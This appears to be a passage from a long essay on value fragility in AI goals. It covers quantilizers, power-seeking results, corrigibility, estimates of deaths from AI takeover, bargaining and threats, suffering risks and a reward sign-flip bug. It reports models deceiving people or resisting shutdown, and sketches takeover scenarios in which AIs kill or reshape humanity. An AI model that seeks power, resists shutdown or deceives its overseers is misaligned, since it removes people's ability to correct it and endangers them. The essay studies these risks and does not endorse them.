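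Even a half-hearted attempt to make paperclips produces almost nothing that people value. When two sets of values are similar, though, mildly pursuing either one tends to lead to similar actions until extremal Goodhart sets in. Carlsmith therefore thinks that some degree of extremity matters to the argument, but he doesn't know how much.

### Stopping at good enough

The simplest alternative to a maximizer is a satisficer, which accepts any option that meets some threshold. Suppose the AI without boredom accepts any future that it scores at 0.9 or more. It scores the endless replay at 1 and a varied civilization at 0.95, so it would accept either. If it considers the varied civilization first, people get a good future. But a plan to copy one afternoon is much shorter than a plan for a whole civilization, so an AI that considered short plans first would probably choose the replay.

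A satisficer might also build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions this objection and describes the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, that might avoid it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as a list of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions a human might take.

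If a human would take some action with probability *p*, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*/*q*. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the human's, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If *q* is 0.01 and the human's expected harm is 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1.

The worst case for a quantilizer occurs when the harmful actions all have high scores. Suppose one human action in a thousand is a disaster, and every disaster ranks in the top 1%. Disasters then make up a tenth of the actions in that top 1%, which the quantilizer chooses from. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always chooses the top-ranked action, even if that action is a disaster.

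Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. *When to use quantilization*, by the researcher Ryan Carey, points out that if the AI instead gets extra points for resembling a human and maximizes the total, it still tends to settle on one action, which could have an unlimited hidden loss.

The earlier example of a language model with three possible answers shows how the choice of *q* matters. The proxy gives the highest score to the third answer, which is rare and poor.

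| Fraction *q* | How often the third answer appears | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A designer who could see only the proxy score would keep reducing *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this, comparing *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The paper also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from.

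Suppose the AI without boredom samples from the plans that human planners would propose for a galaxy, and one plan in a million is an endless replay. With *q* = 0.01, the AI chooses a replay at most one time in ten thousand. Its people would have varied lives only because the planners care about variety, since the AI doesn't. If it sampled instead from random arrangements of matter, almost everything in the top 1% would probably be worthless. A quantilizer can therefore make up for a missing value by sampling from the plans of people who have that value, but this doesn't make the goal itself harmless.

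### When the guarantee is worth little

The bound on harm is less useful when human actions also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the planners' proposals have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the proxy ranks all the harmful proposals above the others, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 loses 1,000 every time. The bound still holds if we count only harms, but the proposals' average harm is then 500, so the bound is 500/0.5 = 1,000.

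Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms do not. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because an AI's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms. Deciding what to do with the galaxies is such a task.

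Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, a car was supposed to drive over a hill to a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. The third was pinball, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earned endless points but carried a hidden penalty. Agents trained to maximize the scores exploited the flaws. The car stayed on the wrong hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

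The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human attempts, and they did better than the maximizers by the true measure in all three games. But a quantilizer substantially outperformed plain imitation of all the human attempts only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In these small tests, most of the safety came from copying people, and pursuing the flawed score usually added little.

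According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer has a 10% chance of causing disaster in each of a hundred independent decisions, at least one disaster is almost certain, whereas a human with a 0.1% chance each time would have a total risk below 10%. LessWrong's glossary entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

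### Values without an inner grader

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that an agent can hold values without searching for the plans that best exploit an inner grader. In a design with a grader, one part of the system proposes plans and another scores them. If the first part searches for the highest-scoring plan, it will find a bad plan whenever the grader mistakenly scores one above the good plans.

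People don't seem to work like this. A mother's love for her daughter affects which plans occur to her and how she compares them. She doesn't search for the plan that would most strongly convince her that the girl is happy, which might be to take a drug that made her believe it. She would refuse the drug because it does nothing for her daughter. If an AI's values worked the same way, a small error in its concept of happiness might stay small, because the AI wouldn't search for the strangest thing that fitted the concept.

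Turner's argument helps much less when a value is missing. An AI without boredom replays the afternoon because that is a good future by its own values, not because it is exploiting a grader's mistake.

It is also unclear whether training would produce values like the mother's. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting the AI's motivations to match future reward more closely, which tends to make them fit the reward function too well, including its errors. If human approval were part of the reward, for instance, the AI might force people to approve.

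### When maximizing a guess is reasonable

AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has analysed when an agent that is uncertain about human values should simply maximize its best guess of those values. One important factor is whether value has diminishing returns.

Suppose an AI estimates a 60% chance that people want only music and a 40% chance that they want only gardens. If value is proportional to the resources devoted to what people want, producing only music has the highest expected value, 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an even split. If value instead grows with the square root of those resources, producing only music still has an expected value of 0.6, but devoting 69% of resources to music and 31% to gardens raises it to 0.72. Maximizing expected value then leads the AI to hedge.

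Maximization is therefore not enough to cause extreme behaviour. An AI that understands how uncertain it is about human values, and that most human goods have diminishing returns, can maximize and still produce a balanced future. But it can hedge only among values it has considered. With square-root returns, an AI that thought gardens were only 1% likely to be what people want would devote about a ten-thousandth of its resources to them, and one that had never considered gardens would devote nothing. The AI also has no reason to hedge unless it cares about getting human values right.

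### Would a mild agent stay mild?

A quantilizer limits harm only while it keeps quantilizing, and *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to continue when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI suggests that it will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. This protection depends on how rarely people make such plans. If one human plan in a thousand involves building a powerful maximizer, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might build one up to 10% of the time.

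Mild agents may also seek power. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers as well as maximizers. The basic idea is that if changing an agent's goal can steer it to any of many outcomes, and most of those outcomes require power, then most goals will lead it to seek power. Suppose an AI can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off and nine others by staying on. If it picks its favourite of the ten, and each is equally likely to be the favourite, it will stay on 90% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do the same if its base distribution treated the ten outcomes as equally likely. But if its base distribution matched what people would do in its position, and they would resist being switched off only once in a million times, it would resist at most once in a hundred thousand.

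A more general argument is that capable agents will become maximizers because any other way of acting is wasteful. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She will pay a little for each swap and end up with her original drink and less money. According to coherence arguments, which Yudkowsky has long defended, powerful agents will avoid such losses and therefore act as if they were maximizing a consistent utility function.

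In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith is very sceptical of this inference. He argues that an agent can have consistent preferences at every moment without pursuing the same goal over time. For example, someone might refuse to lie today even though she knows her refusal will lead her to tell five lies tomorrow. She isn't minimizing lies, but her preferences today need not be circular. Carlsmith adds that even if such an agent is at some disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage matters. Charisma and energy seem to do far more for a person's success than immunity to traps like the one with the drinks.

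A perfectly coherent agent can want very little, such as exactly one paperclip and no more. However, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. They add that more matter and energy could always help an AI get what it wants a little more reliably. An AI that wanted only one paperclip might fill a galaxy with instruments to check that the paperclip was still there.

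Carlsmith replies that one open-ended preference doesn't determine what the AI does overall, because its other motives or the risk of failing might outweigh its desire for more resources. This is a good reply to the claim that such an AI would attempt a takeover, but it is less helpful once an AI already controls the future. The AI could then use spare galaxies with almost no risk or sacrifice, so even a weak open-ended preference could determine what it did with them.

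Competition also favours agents that pursue outcomes hard. Carlsmith expects people to want AIs that work tenaciously for years towards goals such as making money, and he grants that this is harder for an AI that won't break the law. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that optimize all the galaxies for the rest of time. Competition may therefore produce agents that are much more single-minded than a quantilizer but have less far-reaching goals than a paperclip maximizer.

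### What mildness costs

If an AI has the right values, optimizing less makes the future worse. How much worse depends on how value is distributed among the options.

In the earlier example of a million designs for a civilization, suppose the designs' values follow the same rule as city sizes, so that the tenth-best design is worth a tenth as much as the best. An AI with perfect values that picks at random from the top 1% achieves, on average, about a thousandth of the best design's value. If the designs' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would achieve over 99%. On a view where value has a low ceiling, the AI could make up for a mediocre design by building more star systems.

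On linear, fat-tailed views of value, making AIs mild therefore doesn't avoid fragility, because a mild AI loses almost all achievable value even when it has exactly the right goals. Mildness might still be a better gamble than a maximizer with distorted goals, but only because both would probably fall far short of what was possible. On an easygoing view, mildness sacrifices little value, so it could be worthwhile just for its protection against errors.

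Searching mildly is also different from using resources mildly. A paperclip maker that searched less thoroughly might settle for an inefficient factory but still cover every planet with factories, leaving people nothing. One whose goal was only a warehouse full of paperclips would leave nearly everything to others, and most of the future's value would then depend on what they did with it. An AI with alien goals could therefore do little damage if those goals required few resources, even if it searched thoroughly for the best way to achieve them.

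### Rejecting bad actions

In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong goals. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. They could instead aim for an AI with imperfect values that is corrigible, meaning roughly that it follows instructions, accepts correction and doesn't try to seize control.

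Carlsmith thinks corrigibility tolerates more error because it is more like recognizing cats in photographs than creating the most catlike image possible. An image classifier can represent cats somewhat differently from the way humans do and still identify nearly all of them, even in unfamiliar settings. Similarly, a corrigible AI has to recognize and reject actions that would violate its instructions, but it doesn't have to find the most obedient action conceivable.

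Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI might still reject every lie that would help it gain power. Two honest people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying, and we can still trust both of them in real life. Even if the AI searched for the most "schmonest" action possible, Carlsmith doubts that this strange action would normally involve taking over the world, because power is useful for almost any plan about the long-term future but not especially useful for being honest.

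Carlsmith says he has seen no argument that a slight change in a corrigible AI's standards would probably make it seize power. But he admits that relying on such AIs would be extremely dangerous, and he wants to use AIs of intermediate ability to develop something safer.

One reader replied to the essay that a goal and a constraint on it work against each other. Suppose there are a thousand ways to gain control and 990 of them involve lying. An AI that refuses to lie but wants what control would bring still has the other ten. Carlsmith calls this perhaps the most central concern about corrigibility, and thinks it is less serious if people can also limit the AI's options. The reader would prefer an AI whose main goal was to keep people in control, so that its planning and its restraint had the same aim. But the AI would also optimize that goal, which could be slightly wrong too.

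The essay also quotes a recent comment by Yudkowsky that narrows the disagreement. He expects some parts of an AI's goals to look roughly right in training, but he expects the futures that score highest on those goals to be very different from what the designers hoped for. He doesn't expect current methods to produce an AI that values love, happiness and novelty but not music. So in his view too, much of the danger comes from an AI seeking the highest-scoring futures. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly over whether developers can build powerful AIs that never do this.

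There is limited evidence on how single-mindedly current AIs pursue their goals. Carlsmith observes that when models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do so for recognizable reasons, such as completing a task or avoiding harm. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports signs of "fitness-seeking", in which a model pursues whatever training selects for, such as a high score, and argues that such desires could take little to satisfy, since a developer can simply award the score. That would work for an AI that only wanted a good score, but much less well for one that wanted to be as certain as possible of its score, because it could always use more resources to protect it.

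### Which flaws need a maximizer?

Whether a flaw needs strong optimization to do damage depends largely on what would happen without such optimization. The table compares two AIs with the same flaw. One chooses among plans that ordinary people might make, and the other searches all possible futures for the one it ranks highest.

| Flaw in the AI's goals | Choosing among ordinary human plans | Searching for the extreme |
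|---|---|---|
| A concept that is wrong only in strange cases | Little harm | Possibly ruinous |
| Slightly wrong weights, with diminishing returns to each good | Little harm | Little harm |
| Slightly wrong weights, with no diminishing returns in the AI's objective | Little harm | One good crowds out the rest |
| No concern for variety | Variety mostly survives | Endless replay |
| No concern for experience, when designing new minds | Depends on which designs are common | All or nothing |
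| A concept that is wrong in common cases | Serious harm | Serious harm, often on a larger scale |

Maximization best explains the loss when an AI's concepts are distorted but work well in everyday life. The AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty may do nothing terrible unless its search is extreme. The same explanation fits when an AI lacks a value that the existing world already provides. An AI with no concern for variety that manages an existing city would find people already living varied lives. It would destroy that variety only if it looked for something it ranked higher and was willing to rebuild the city to get it.

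When an AI creates something new, there may be no existing good for it to leave alone. Suppose an AI is indifferent to whether its digital workers are conscious. If it is mild and chooses among ordinary designs, some of the workers may be conscious by chance, whereas a maximizer uses only the most efficient design, so either all of them are conscious or none are. Mildness therefore avoids the worst result but also gives up the best, and it makes no difference if none of the ordinary designs is conscious.

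Some errors cause harm even without maximization. If an AI believes that a common kind of conscious worker feels nothing, it might leave those workers in misery just by running its factories in the usual way. Weaker optimization would reduce the damage only if it led to fewer factories, and people who shared the AI's mistake could cause the same misery.

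## When human values get only a small weight

An AI might understand everything people value and want all of it, undistorted, but care a million times more about something else, such as calculating digits of pi. The future it creates could be worth anything from nothing to almost as much as the best possible future, rather than about a millionth as much, as it would be if value fell in proportion to the error in the AI's goals. The value depends on what share of its resources the AI's utility function gives to human values, and on how much that share is worth under the evaluator's moral view.

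### Dividing a hundred billion stars

Suppose the AI controls 100 billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way contains, and can use each star for only one goal. It uses *a* stars for pi and *h* stars for human values, which have a weight *w* of 0.000001.

If the AI's utility is linear in stars, it equals (1 − *w*)*a* + *wh*, where *a* is the number of stars used for pi and *h* the number used for human values. Switching a star from pi to human values gains a millionth of a unit and loses almost a whole unit, however many have already been switched. Human values therefore get no stars, and would get none even at a weight of 49%.

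If the utility is logarithmic, (1 − *w*) ln *a* + *w* ln *h*, each extra star for a goal adds less than the one before. The AI divides the stars so that one more would add the same amount to either side, which means *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/*a*. Each goal's share of the stars then equals its weight, so human values get 100,000 stars.

The table adds two more curves and shows how good each result is on a linear moral view and on the bounded view used earlier, where a common-sense utopia around one star has 80% of the maximum value. These ratings apply only if the AI uses the human stars as well as people would and nothing good or bad happens around the other stars.

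| AI's utility from *x* stars for a goal | Stars for human values | Linear rating | Bounded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √*x* | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | 0.15 |
| ln *x* | 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| −1/*x* | 100 million | 10⁻³ | 1.00 |

The logarithmic AI's 100,000 flourishing star systems therefore have a millionth of the best future's value on the linear view and almost all of it on the bounded view.

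If an AI's utility is linear, what a weight of one in a million means depends on the units. If the AI measured happiness in minutes instead of hours, the same attitude would correspond to a different weight. If its utility is logarithmic, changing the units only adds a constant, so the AI would still divide resources the same way.

Returns could also diminish at different rates for the two goals. Suppose an AI's utility is *a* + 5 ln *h*, where *a* is the number of stars devoted to pi and *h* the number devoted to human values. It will give human values five stars whether it owns a hundred stars or a hundred billion, and devote the rest to pi. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly expect that as very rich people grow richer, most of their wealth will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.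 These preferences might be altruistic, but they could also be self-interested, such as a desire for ever more shrines to oneself.

Even a linear AI that gives human values a tiny weight might do a lot for them if a star can serve them and still serve the AI's main goal almost as well. Suppose the AI calculates pi with conscious digital workers and, by human standards, no use of a star is better than supporting happy workers. If making the workers happy reduces their output by less than a millionth, the AI will do it around all 100 billion stars.

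### Would slight kindness save us?

Keeping the existing population alive might also take almost none of an AI's resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them because it could use their atoms and the energy in living things, and because people might build a rival AI. Even if it ignored Earth, the planet would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy.

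The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the important question is whether the AI would care a tiny amount. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. If it spared people, it would lose resources mostly through delay, probably closer to a month than a year, because it would have to keep Earth habitable while its industry expanded. If the AI had 100 billion stars, it would give up the equivalent of between a tenth of a star and 100 stars. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or even treating fictional characters well.

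In a related exchange that year, Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whether weaker agents that already exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. He estimated that humans spend far more than a millionth, and found it odd to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. He argued that an AI with many messy, unrelated preferences would have many chances for one of them to involve kindness, and that training would put almost no pressure on it to lose such a small amount. He granted that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

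Humans are only one example, and people may tend to think their own quirks are common. Christiano answered that this bias would be a problem if he had predicted that AIs will like art, since people ask about art only because they like it, whereas any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it. His argument removes one source of bias, but a single example is still weak evidence about minds that develop very differently.

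Soares thinks an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he expects it to produce an optimized "facsimile" of them. People who preserved a wilderness might also end the suffering of its animals or change it to suit their own taste. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might leave something that people today would not recognize as human. It might instead spend a trillionth of its resources granting wishes, and only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve. Soares guesses that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted.

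Christiano replied that most people who tried to help another species would ask what it wanted, and try something else if it hated their help. He thinks an AI could avoid doing something people consider as bad as death without working out exactly what they would want on reflection. Soares worried that creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. His worry is a good reason to doubt that slight kindness would lead to a good future, but a weaker reason to doubt that people would survive. Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

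### A small share or a small preference

Ryan Greenblatt later estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people physically alive would take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, and that keeping them only as uploaded minds might take a trillionth. He thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motivation to do so, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would compensate them.

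A small motivation might not be enough if the AI were impatient, if several AIs were racing to expand, or if the AI never acted on such a minor priority. It would also do little to stop an AI from killing people during the takeover, since killing them might improve its chances of success. Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counted people as dead if an AI changed them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, so many of Soares's facsimiles would not count as survivors.

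A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an agent can care slightly about something and still give it none of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, not 1% apples. Even if saving Earth means giving up just a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could be an entire galaxy, which an AI could use for something it likes better.

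Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources however rich one is. He thinks people often care this way, and suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it. Another objection in the discussion was that a superintelligence probably wouldn't stay insensitive to scale in this way, because doing so would interfere with many of its abilities.

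The two sides in effect disagree about which row of the table describes an AI's concern for people. The commenter's shopper is linear, while Greenblatt's AI behaves more like the logarithmic one, or like a person who won't kill for a small gain. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought payment from others was a more likely incentive.

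### People can survive in a nearly worthless future

Human survival doesn't guarantee that the future as a whole will be good. A reader of Redwood Research's post imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it wouldn't give them any stars beyond what they needed to live. If they kept one star out of 100 billion and used it perfectly, a linear view would rate that future at 10⁻¹¹ of the best possible value, even though nobody had died. The reader thought an AI was very unlikely to have preferences like these.

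Conversely, an AI that gave great weight to happiness but none to existing people might kill everyone and fill space with happier minds. A total utilitarian could rate that future very highly. Greenblatt would call it human extinction, but under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition it isn't extinction, because morally valuable successors replace humanity.

Soares admits that people might get a small future on an asteroid, in an alien zoo or even around a star, but says this matters little compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that most people care far more about whether they and the people they love will be killed. Christiano's argument is about survival, and he doesn't claim that slight kindness would make the whole future good. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought that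 handing over the universe would be a grave and irreversible decision even if nobody died.

### Many agents, none with your values

The discussion so far has assumed that a single AI divides the stars, but power might be spread among many AIs or people with different goals. In his 2024 essay on value fragility and takeover, Carlsmith asks whether this would make the future less fragile. He imagines an agent with no power, and many powerful agents whose values all differ at least slightly from hers. Multi-polar value fragility is the claim that if the powerful agents intensely optimize the future together, it will still be worth very little to her.

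One argument for this claim is that sophisticated agents can gain by bargaining to agree on a single combined set of goals. They would then act like one agent with slightly wrong values, so the original argument for fragility would apply. They might instead divide the universe and each optimize its own part. If one agent fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the result is more varied than a universe of paperclips but may be no better for someone who values none of these things.

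Many people feel that having several powerful agents must help, and Carlsmith considers three possible reasons. The first is that one of them might have exactly the powerless agent's values. This isn't an objection to the claim, which assumes that all the powerful agents have different values from hers, and exact agreement might be unlikely even among many agents. The second is that rivals might stop one another from optimizing to extremes. Carlsmith has trouble finding a convincing example, since an agent with rivals can still do the most extreme thing its situation allows. The third is that agents that constantly have to deal with one another might create something healthier than any of them would alone. He thinks this idea deserves more work, but he doesn't see why the result would be better by the powerless agent's values.

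Plurality can still help if some agent might have the right values. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of having them, independently of the others, and the best future has a value of 1. If one AI gets all 100 billion stars, the expected value is 0.01 on either view. If a thousand AIs get 100 million stars each, about ten of them will probably have the right values. On the linear view, the expected value is still 0.01. On the bounded view, it is almost 1, because at least one AI is nearly certain to have the right values and 100 million stars are more than enough. But if the AIs all learned from similar data by similar methods, they might all make the same mistake, and having a thousand of them would hardly help.

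### Trading for a better future

Forethought's essay considers what happens if at least one person in a million, weighted by power, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to use most of their resources to promote it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade between such people and everyone else is the most likely route to a mostly great future if the target is narrow. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view, because in his case nobody with power has the right values.

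Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. The minority would have to offer something in return, which might be possible if the two groups value different things. For example, one might want stars near Earth, or want resources soon, while the other doesn't mind where its resources are or how long it has to wait for them.

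Groups can also agree on a hybrid good. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If each group considers these beings 90% as good a use of resources as its own ideal, then each gets 90% of its maximum value when all the resources go to creating them, compared with 50% if the groups split the resources equally and each pursued its own ideal.

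Two agents with different linear views have much less to gain from trade, because both want every galaxy and each may have a particular idea of what to do with it. Similar values can even make a compromise harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who care about worship but believe in different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer may have more to gain by trading with the environmentalist than with the other believer.

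If the correct view is linear, the outcome depends heavily on how many resources its supporters start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that about one in ten people with nearly linear preferences will be altruistic. If everyone in this group has equal wealth and all the altruists agree on the correct view, they start with about a tenth of the group's resources. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of a future in which humanity survives was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade.

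The parties also have to prefer trading to fighting. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that this depends partly on how much they can gain by cooperating. With logarithmic utility, a party still gains a lot by taking 90% of a fixed stock of resources instead of half. But suppose cooperation would make the total a thousand times larger, and a failed grab would leave each party with half the original amount. Trying to take 90% of the larger total, instead of accepting half, is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. A party with linear utility has reason to take much bigger risks, up to about a 44% chance of failure.

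Trade also requires people to have resources, which they won't if one AI already controls everything. A small ruling group is less likely than a large one to include anyone with the right values, but a majority vote could ban whatever a minority cares about most. People with modest wants might accept a small share in a bargain now, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear, meaning they value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and much harder to satisfy.

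### What threats can undo

An agent can also bargain by threatening to do something the other side hates. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob may think the world would have been better without her.

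Even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose trade secures 90% of the best possible value, but agents use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If each unit of resources used this way cancels the good from a hundred units, the total is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction. Threats can also do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do make them.

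Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how good the future would be on different moral views if agents used a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats. A mostly great future seems likely only if value has a ceiling, goods and bads count jointly, and bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. If goods and bads count separately, each may reach its limit, which would make the future worth nothing or less. On linear views, a mostly great future is uncertain at best. If people could prevent such threats, the future would fall short of mostly great only on linear views.

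Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied threats in depth, and there is little public work on them, partly because describing how threats work could encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They also recommend reserving a small fraction of all resources for moral views that are easy to satisfy. For example, setting aside 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would, on a linear view, give up only a billionth of the possible value.

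## When partial overlap is worse than none

Even if nobody makes threats, a future can be worse than extinction, and farmed animals show how this could happen. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Far fewer chickens would suffer if people had no use for them, because farmed animals exist only because people want something from them, and many live badly because people care much less about how they feel.

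An AI that wants only paperclips has little reason to create minds. An AI that wants minds to exist, but doesn't care whether they suffer or whether they refuse the lives it gives them, may create as many as it can. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them were in agony, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, over a billion times the number of people alive today. They use "suffering risk", or "s-risk", for the possibility of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

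### Almost getting it right

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, discusses "near misses" on his website Reducing Suffering. He uses the term for attempts that almost succeed in giving an AI human values, possibly with disastrous results.

In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds slightly abnormal brains, and the creatures suffer from severe depression or anxiety. The AI isn't trying to cause suffering, so there is far less suffering than there could be. But an AI with no interest in happiness would not have built these creatures.

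Caring about more kinds of creatures could make this mistake worse. A human brain has about 28 times as many neurons as a cow's, so Tomasik suggests that an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If the AI got the cows' minds wrong and made them miserable, someone who thinks a cow matters a tenth as much as a human would count their misery as 2.8 times as bad as one human's.

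Concern for animals can already backfire this way. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters wait to trap the birds again. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes, but thinks this may not be true for a powerful AI.

### Would paperclips be painless?

Sotala and Gloor argue that even an AI with no interest in minds might create a great deal of suffering. It would need robots and software workers, and if pain was the most efficient way to control them, it would have no reason to spare them. The workers might feel no joy to balance the pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed might only have a use for negative emotions. It might also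 study people by running simulations detailed enough to be conscious.

Evolution's use of pain is weak evidence about what an AI would choose, because evolution could only modify animals that already existed. A robot might be able to protect itself with a warning signal that doesn't hurt. Still, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) notes that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, so a future in which an AI makes paperclips might be somewhat worse than an empty one.

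### A reversed sign

Tomasik's most extreme example is an AI with a perfect description of human values, V. A cosmic ray flips one sign in its memory, and the AI now maximizes −V, creating the worst future it can by human standards. With a less accurate description of human values, the same error would do less harm.

Small errors in a message can have a similar effect. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to tell a colleague that an email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Tomasik notes that a reply in gibberish would have done no harm.

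*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an accident at OpenAI while researchers were training a language model on people's ratings of its text. They had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when it started from an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop training, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

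The bug prompted a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a similar mistake could ruin the future. One participant argued that nearly everything else about the AI would have to be right for that to happen. If its description of human values was poor, reversing the sign would produce an AI that used people for fuel and building material, much as a paperclip maximizer would. The participant also thought the output of OpenAI's model was far from the worst possible.

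Another participant thought there was less than a one in a million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In their experience, systems with a sign error usually fail to learn at all, and they thought people could switch off one that did learn before it became capable enough to stop them. The risk would be greater if developers built a very capable AI first and then inserted a goal, but the participant doubted that they would. Someone else in the discussion said their initial estimate would have been about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading this argument. These numbers are personal guesses and don't refer to exactly the same event.

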